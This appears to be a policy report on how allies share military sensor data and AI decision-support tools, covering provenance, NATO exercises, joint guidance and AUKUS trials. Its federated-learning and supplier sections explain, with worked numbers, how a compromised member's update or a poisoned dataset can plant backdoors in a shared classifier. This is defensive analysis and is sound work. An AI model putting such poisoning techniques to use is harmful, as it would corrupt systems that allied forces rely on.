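An ally may have good reasons to remove provenance, the record of where data came from and how it was processed, before sharing the data. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) notes that coalition partners may withhold raw data because it could reveal where a camera or other sensor is. *ProvAbs* (2014) notes that provenance can be more sensitive than the data it describes. It can also reveal what the ally was looking for, such as ships that slow down near a particular undersea cable. *On Optimizing the Trade-off between Privacy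 and Utility in Data Provenance* (2021) examines whether people can obscure provenance enough to hide the underlying database query while keeping the provenance useful.

Even an accurate error estimate can reveal a radar's position. Suppose A's radar measures distance to within 30 m and direction to within 0.3 degrees. For a ship 40 km away, 0.3 degrees is about 210 m sideways, so the ship lies within a narrow ellipse whose long axis is at right angles to the line from the radar. Anyone who has the ellipses for two ships in different directions can draw those lines and find the radar where they cross. A can hide the direction to its radar by reporting a circle with a radius of 210 m instead, but the circle covers seven times the area of the ellipse.

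Cheney and Perera (2014) warn in *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization* that simply leaving out parts of a provenance record may make it impossible to certify where the data came from, which is the record's purpose. Several partial solutions exist.

Huckins's *Evolution of a Standard* explains that STANAG 4607, the NATO format for radar data on moving ground targets, can carry very detailed data for targeting or less detailed data for general awareness. Ally A could similarly share less detailed ship tracks with ally B, and use the Data Quality Framework's granularity dimension to tell B that it had rounded the values. B could then avoid mistaking deliberate rounding for a poor sensor.

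NATO intelligence staffs already grade reports with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. These grades let a nation share its judgment of a source without revealing the source, but nations may apply the scale differently. The receiving nation could calibrate each ally's grades against its own observations. If 48 of 50 tracks that one ally marked as reliable proved correct, but only 40 of 50 from another did, it should give the first ally's mark more weight. A good record doesn't guarantee that a source is still reliable, because an enemy may wait for a crisis before corrupting it. Grades also can't show that two reports came from the same radar.

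**Trusted third parties.** In a civilian scheme described by C2PA, a "trust broker" examines technical evidence from a device and returns a verdict, which is added to the file's provenance record. A military broker, perhaps a NATO office cleared to see ally A's raw detections, could sign a statement that a working radar had measured a ship independently of AIS. Ally B would learn that the measurement was independent without learning which radar A had used. But the broker would need time, would depend on the evidence A chose to show, and would become an attractive target.

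Two nations could also jointly vouch for a track. *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017) uses labels that separately list who may read data and who vouches for it, and treats data that two parties jointly vouch for as more trustworthy than data from one. The "releasable to" field in the NATO label covers only the readers. Joint vouching would add little if the second nation had just copied the first nation's track.

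**Sealed records.** A can keep the full history secret but send B a signed hash of it. According to Trust over IP's *KSWG ACDC specification*, a receiver can verify who signed a hash without seeing the data behind it. If the track later proves false, A can disclose the history to investigators, who can confirm that nobody rewrote it after the event. A has to include a long random number in the hashed record. Without one, if the record contained only the name of one of A's 60 radars, B could hash all 60 names and find the match. Sealing supports investigation and deters lying, but it doesn't help B decide at 14:09.

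An ally that removes details from data before sharing it should at least mark what it has removed. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* provides for a list of redacted statements, so a reader can see that something is missing. The receiving ally's AI decision-support system could then display "sensor withheld" instead of treating an empty field as unimportant.

Allies can also share trained models instead of data. In federated learning, each nation trains a model on its own data and the partners combine the results. This protects the raw data and uses less bandwidth on slow satellite links, but allies can't inspect the data that one another's models learned from. A poisoned dataset in one country could affect the model they all use.

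The most useful compromise for the ship would probably be a code that stands for the radar without identifying it. B could see that two tracks came from the same sensor, count them once, and discard everything from that sensor if A later found a fault. A would have to change the code regularly, perhaps every day, because a long series of tracks under one code would reveal the area the radar covers.

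### What exercises have tested

CWIX, NATO's largest annual interoperability exercise, tests whether national systems can exchange and use each other's data. In 2025, nearly 3,000 people ran over 25,000 tests on more than 570 systems and capabilities, according to Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025). The exercise featured NATO's Maven and INSPECT, a tool meant to check continuously whether systems conform to NATO standards. Such a tool would find a missing or badly formatted field, but it could miss a false position entered in the correct format.

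Official totals for 2026 differ. Allied Command Transformation (2026) counted more than 4,000 participants from 46 nations and over 30,000 tests, while NCIA (2026) reported nearly 4,000 participants, over 41 nations and more than 25,000 tests. Neither published a pass rate. Allied Command Transformation said that some systems worked as intended, while others had integration problems that appeared only when dozens of nations connected.

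Switzerland used the exercise to test data labelling at the gateway to its military networks. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) describes the purpose as controlling data flows and preventing unauthorised disclosure. The Swiss were still analysing the results at the end of July.

The British-led carrier group around HMS Prince of Wales used common standards on its 2025 deployment, Operation Highmast, as partners joined and left. Virtru's *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240* reports that the group shared classified data successfully, but that commanders were frustrated at having to run older, separate networks alongside the new approach. Virtru has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its account covers access and speed but gives no figures on the accuracy of the shared data.

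Other results also concern connection. Airwayz (2026) reports that one company's command software earned a certificate at a NATO counter-drone exercise in May 2026 for connecting with 31 systems that combine sensor data and 15 on the sensor side. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre used Maven to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses, which tested Maven as a tool for running exercises.

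Allied Command Transformation argues that allies must be able to understand, trust and act on data, not just receive them. Yet none of the published accounts of CWIX in 2025 and 2026 mentions a test in which one nation sent another a false track to see whether anyone would notice.

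## What can allies build together, and what stands in the way?

Allies can write security guidance together, attack one another's systems in tests, warn one another of manipulation, and share training data or models. They have published the most about guidance and the least about shared data and models. Many of the results in the table come from NATO or from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

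| Form of cooperation | What allies have delivered | What is missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Common guidance | Three joint documents between May 2025 and May 2026 | Figures on who follows them |
| Joint tests | AUKUS trials in 2023 and 2024; a NATO test campaign in 2026 | Measured results |
| Shared warnings | General alerts; a missile-warning link between three countries | A working channel for reports of manipulated data |
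| Shared data and models | AI tools that AUKUS partners combined in trials | Pooled training data or a common model in military use |

### Common guidance

The May 2025 guidance on AI data security gives allied staffs one list of practices for hashing, signing and checking data. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended it to defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others, in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. Because the guidance is only advice, if nation A signs its training data and nation B doesn't, B has broken no rule, and A can't tell from B's finished model that the data was unsigned.

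Two more documents followed within a year. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners published the first, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which covers the supply chain: data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It has a wider group of signatories, with agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining those of the Five Eyes countries, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

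The joint version's additions to an earlier text, listed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), include advice to quarantine and test AI data before using it internally, and to test whether models perform as expected. Quarantining and testing data would help against a contractor's poisoned dataset, but testing model performance would miss most backdoors, which stay hidden without their trigger. The text that NCSC-NZ published also lets each organisation decide which measures to put first. That flexibility makes it easier for eight countries to sign, but two allies can follow the guidance and still protect their data very differently.

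On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries released guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Three documents in a year is fast for so many governments. They are the only joint products so far that a small ally can download and use without requesting access.

### Joint tests and red teams

AUKUS members have gone beyond guidance and attacked one another's equipment in a trial. During TORVICE, held in Australia, American and British self-driving vehicles carried out missions such as route reconnaissance while the Australians used electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on satellite navigation against them, according to *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. A Pentagon official quoted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described "rigorous red teaming" of the systems.

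Having one ally attack and two defend is a good design because developers who test their own vehicle tend to try the attacks they have already thought of. But Dstl reports only that there were "a large number of missions", not how many failed or which attack did the most damage. Like DARPA's SABER programme, the trial tested vehicles, not the software that advises a headquarters.

A later experiment came closer to decision support. At Project Convergence in 2024, a US-led exercise, the three countries ran AI algorithms in sequence to help detect targets and make decisions, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Each algorithm's output becomes the next one's input, so errors accumulate. Three algorithms that are each right 90% of the time would together be right only 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming their errors are independent and any error spoils the result. It is also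 harder to establish whose part failed when the software comes from several nations.

The partners have been slower to put this work into service. In December 2023, AUKUS defence ministers announced plans to integrate the technology into national programmes during 2024. In August 2024, Janes reported that Dstl had said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". The trial reports do not show that the partners met the 2024 target.

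NATO has expanded its testing facilities. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), the alliance's innovation accelerator, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres by March 2024, and a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026. The page gives no results from that campaign. The large CWIX exercise mainly tested whether systems could connect.

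### NATO's AI Strategy and its Review Board

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI Strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance released only a summary with few details at the time. One of the summary's four aims is to protect and monitor the alliance's AI. Its nine desired outcomes include interoperable AI systems and the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing them.

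The summary is weakest on manipulation. Its passage on adversarial interference covers disinformation, international norms and foresight, but does not mention poisoned training data or spoofed sensors. Elsewhere, NATO says that AI needs "trusted, quality data" but does not explain how to establish whether data can be trusted. The strategy therefore sets a direction but contains no requirement that could be used to pass or fail a particular system.

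The Data and AI Review Board, to which each member country nominates one person, is supposed to supply such requirements. Its task is to turn NATO's six principles for responsible use, which include reliability and traceability, into practical tools, above all a certification standard. The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, almost three years after the deadline, lists the start of this work but not its completion. The board may have finished the standard without publicising it.

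NATO describes the standard as a process standard, so even once it is finished, a certificate would show only that developers had followed certain steps. For the howitzer classifier, nation B might learn that nation A had documented its training data, but not whether a painted panel could fool the model. Compliance would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies but voluntary for member countries. Until the standard is finished, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess themselves. The board also has to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption, which limits how demanding the standard can be.

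### Warnings that an ally can use

The Five Eyes agencies have jointly warned that AI makes attacks faster and more complex, and that organisations have months, not years, to act (iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*). Such a warning may help a security chief obtain a budget, but a headquarters can't use it to decide which of its current data to distrust.

A usable warning would specify which source or software was affected, when, and how to check for the problem. Some warnings would reveal very little. If ally A finds a backdoor in a version of a commercial classifier, it can send ally B the hash of the model file. B can then check within minutes whether it uses the same file, without learning how A found the fault. A warning about a spoofed drone reveals more, because it shows where the drone was and that the attack worked.

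When a nation warns its allies that its systems have been compromised, it bears most of the harm from the disclosure, and they receive most of the benefit. Suppose the admission does the nation 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and saves each of nine allies 2 units. The alliance gains 13 units (9 × 2 − 5), but the nation that reports loses 5. If all ten nations always report and each suffers one attack, every nation loses 5 once and gains 2 nine times, for a net gain of 13. A nation will report only if it expects the others to do the same.

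A trusted office could make sharing a warning less damaging to the victim by removing the victim's name before passing it on. That would work better among NATO's 32 members than among three countries, where the other two could easily guess who the victim was. The office would also have to act quickly. Kunertova notes that NATO depends on national capitals for some cyber operations, which causes delay in a crisis. Secrecy can keep lessons from officers even within a single force, as it reportedly did after the strike in Minab.

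### Training one model without pooling the data

Allies could also train a classifier together. The obvious way is to pool their images in one dataset, but few nations want to share images that reveal what their sensors can do. NATO's new Global Data Marketplace doesn't solve this problem because it offers members commercial space data to buy, not one another's labelled images. NATO launched it with the US Space Force in November to speed up these purchases (NATO, 2026).

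Federated learning leaves the pictures at home. In each round, a coordinator sends every nation the same model. Each nation trains it on its own data and returns only an update, a list of the changes to the model's numbers. The coordinator combines the updates and sends out the new version. With a plain average, each of the model's numbers θ changes as follows:

new θ = old θ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

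where u₁ to uₙ are the updates from n nations.

The weakness is that nobody can inspect the data behind an update. Suppose ten nations train the howitzer classifier. For one of its numbers, nine send an update of +1, and an intruder in the tenth nation's system sends −20. The average is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so one compromised member reverses the change the other nine sent. As with the sensor reports, the extreme value doesn't move the median, which stays at +1.

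However, all ten updates could be honest. The tenth nation may be the only one with pictures of guns under Arctic snow, and −20 may be the change the model needs to recognise them. The median discards this update just as it discards the attack, because it depends only on how the values rank, not on why one differs. The shared model would then work well in the landscapes most members photograph and badly in the far north.

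As a compromise, the coordinator can cap every update between −2 and +2, which makes the average (9 − 2) / 10 = +0.7. The intruder can then slow the training but not reverse it, and the Arctic pictures keep some influence. But an intruder can stay within the cap and push in the same direction every round, and a backdoor may require only modest changes to many numbers.

Privacy and security also conflict here. An update can reveal something about the pictures used to produce it, so nations may want to encrypt their updates so that the coordinator learns only the total. The coordinator then can't calculate a median, cap individual updates by inspecting them, or notice the −20.

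Each nation should therefore test every new version on pictures it has not shared. The Arctic nation would soon notice that the model overlooked guns in snow. It could refuse the new version or train it further for its own use. Such tests could still miss a backdoor, and the median can't remove a backdoor from the model all ten nations started with.

### Secrecy, money and access

Classification rules hold back even simpler forms of sharing. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said the 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). Lynch wants new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release. For AI-processed material, allies also have to settle whose model to use, what data it was trained on and how confident it must be. A model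 trained partly on classified images may itself have to be classified, which could stop an ally from testing it.

Skills and budgets are unequal too. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief by an Estonian think tank, describes military AI adoption across European members as uneven. Small forces are at a disadvantage because a competent red team needs about the same number of people whatever the size of the force. Twenty specialists would be 0.01% of a force of 200,000 but nearly 0.3% of a force of 7,000. An enemy can look for the weakest member, and once allies share tracks, false data from that member may reach everyone.

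Governments also disagree about how much testing is enough. According to ICDS, the United States increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about making AI safe, transparent and accountable. One ally may therefore field a classifier that another considers untested.

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) raises a related dispute over authority, asking whose threshold applies when two allies operate the same autonomous weapons chain but set different conditions for lethal action. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The same idea could work for suspect data. If ally A acts on tracks with a confidence of 0.8 and ally B requires 0.95, shared software should apply each nation's rule to its own forces, and the staffs should know about the difference before a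 crisis.

Finally, allies depend on a few mostly American companies. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Washington decides which allies may use the AI models that are best at finding security flaws. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. At first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it. An ally without such a model has to search its own software for flaws with weaker tools, and an attacker may have better ones. Dependence on private firms is also a concern in communications. *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (The News International, 2026) reported that one major example at NATO's Edge conference in November 2026 was SpaceX's Starlink and its military counterpart Starshield, which Ukraine relies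 on at the front.

### One system or nine?

Lynch wants NATO and its commercial partners to use one AI model and interface. Allies could then compare results directly, test one product thoroughly and train staff who can move between headquarters. But one successful attack could mislead all the allies at once.

Suppose nine allies each need a classifier, and an enemy has a 10% chance of compromising any given supplier's product. The suppliers serve equal numbers of allies, and their products fail independently.

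| Number of suppliers | At least one ally misled | Most allies misled | All allies misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% | 1 in a billion |

An average of 0.9 allies are misled in every row, so diversity doesn't reduce the expected number of failures. It replaces a small chance that every ally is misled at once with a large chance that at least one is. This is usually better, because allies whose systems still work can notice the disagreement and help the one that is misled, but only if they compare results. If they accept one another's tracks without checking, the 61% chance that at least one ally is misled becomes the more important figure.

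The calculation also assumes that each of the nine products is as well protected as a single common system would be. If small national teams test less and the chance of compromise rises from 10% to 30% for each product, the chance that most allies are misled is 9.9%, about the same as with a single common system. Products that build on the same base model or learn from the same dataset may also be compromised together.

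Allies can share standards for labels, formats and tests without making their systems identical. Without shared standards, 32 members would need up to 496 separate arrangements, one for each pair (32 × 31 / 2). It makes sense to share the formats and tests but vary the models, suppliers and sensors. Two or three well-tested products would probably protect the alliance better than a single shared product or a different one for each member. A shared format could still have a flaw that affects everyone using it, so allies need an agreed way to change it quickly.

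### Kunertova on backups and suppliers

Besides rehearsed secondary systems, Kunertova wants NATO to map its dependencies to find single points of failure and to spread its data centres geographically. These measures are useful for losses that everybody notices. Experts in the study considered blinded sensors, misinformation, damaged undersea cables and espionage in suppliers' laboratories the most likely attacks on military AI. A second route for data would directly help with damaged cables.

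A backup route protects much less against manipulation, because it delivers a false track as reliably as a true one. The backup also has to draw on a different source to protect integrity. Kunertova's less prominent proposals address manipulation better. They include vetting the data that enter an AI-DSS, separating training periods from operational use so that staff can isolate poisoned data, and diversifying early-warning systems.

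On suppliers, Kunertova wants a code of conduct, a trusted group of companies, and supply chains that run through friendly countries. Vetting would make it harder for an enemy to plant a backdoor through a contractor. But a small, exclusive group would move the alliance towards the first row of the table. NATO could avoid this by requiring at least two suppliers with different base models for every critical function. ICDS calls for an entire European AI ecosystem, mainly so that Europeans can act without the United States. This would be expensive but could provide a second source.

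The most useful of these proposals may be regular red-teaming and data-poisoning drills with industry. They would cost far less than a new ecosystem and would start producing the measurements that AUKUS and NATO have not published. Kunertova also wants NATO to hide the inner workings of its sensitive AI from adversaries. That makes sense, but allies would need an exception, since they can't judge a system if its workings are hidden from them too.

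### The United States, Japan and South Korea

Northeast Asia is a useful comparison with NATO because its allies are fewer and have less time. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the United States, Japan and South Korea fully activated a system in December 2023 that shares data on North Korean missile launches in real time. They also hold an annual exercise, Freedom Edge. The data-sharing system is more concrete than most of NATO's joint work on AI, although it warns of missiles, not manipulated data.

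In *Glass Cannon in the First Island Chain* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Christopher Lee, a US Army colonel writing in a personal capacity, argues that China could fracture this network without breaking into it. The encrypted links are very hard to penetrate, but electronic attacks on sensors could create ghost tracks, small timing errors and conflicting reports. The aim would be to make commanders hesitate, stop trusting automated recommendations and fall back on their own national data.

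Doubt alone could cause a missile defence to fail. In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes seven minutes to arrive, detection and tracking take one, and the defenders have to launch an interceptor by the fourth minute, which leaves three minutes to decide. If a commander who has recently seen ghost tracks calls an ally to confirm this one, and the call takes four minutes, the interceptor launches too late even though the track was genuine.

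Lee adds a political stage. After a failed interception, China could use forged media to blame a different culprit for each audience, for instance by stirring concerns about sovereignty in Seoul and about constitutional limits in Tokyo. The argument is plausible and consistent with evidence that people become warier of a system after it has failed. But Lee describes what China might do and cites no case of it happening.

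Ariga attributes the problem to institutions. The three countries have separate arrangements for missile defence, space and cyber security, but an attack can cross all of them. If an intruder in a satellite ground station corrupts missile-warning data, the incident falls under all of these arrangements, and it is unclear who must act first. NATO has a standing organisation and hundreds of standardisation agreements through which it could address such a problem, but the Review Board's unfinished work suggests that doing so may take years.

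The network's protection also depends on its size. With three independent sources, taking the median can guard against one false report. If one country stops sharing, the median of the remaining two reports is their average, so a false report shifts it. Losing one partner would remove much of the network's protection, and its technical defence therefore depends partly on political trust. A larger alliance such as NATO can lose a source more easily, provided the others are independent.

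The remedies proposed for the region are modest. Ariga prefers regular contact between mid-level officials to ambitious treaties, because such contact can survive a change of government. These officials would discuss data integrity in warning systems and agree whom to consult when something looks wrong. Lee wants the three forces to train with corrupted sensor data and prolonged loss of satellite navigation, and wants AI-DSS to show how consistent the underlying data are. Lee also points out that a technical fallback helps little if commanders lack the political authority to act when the network fails, so governments should agree on that authority in advance.
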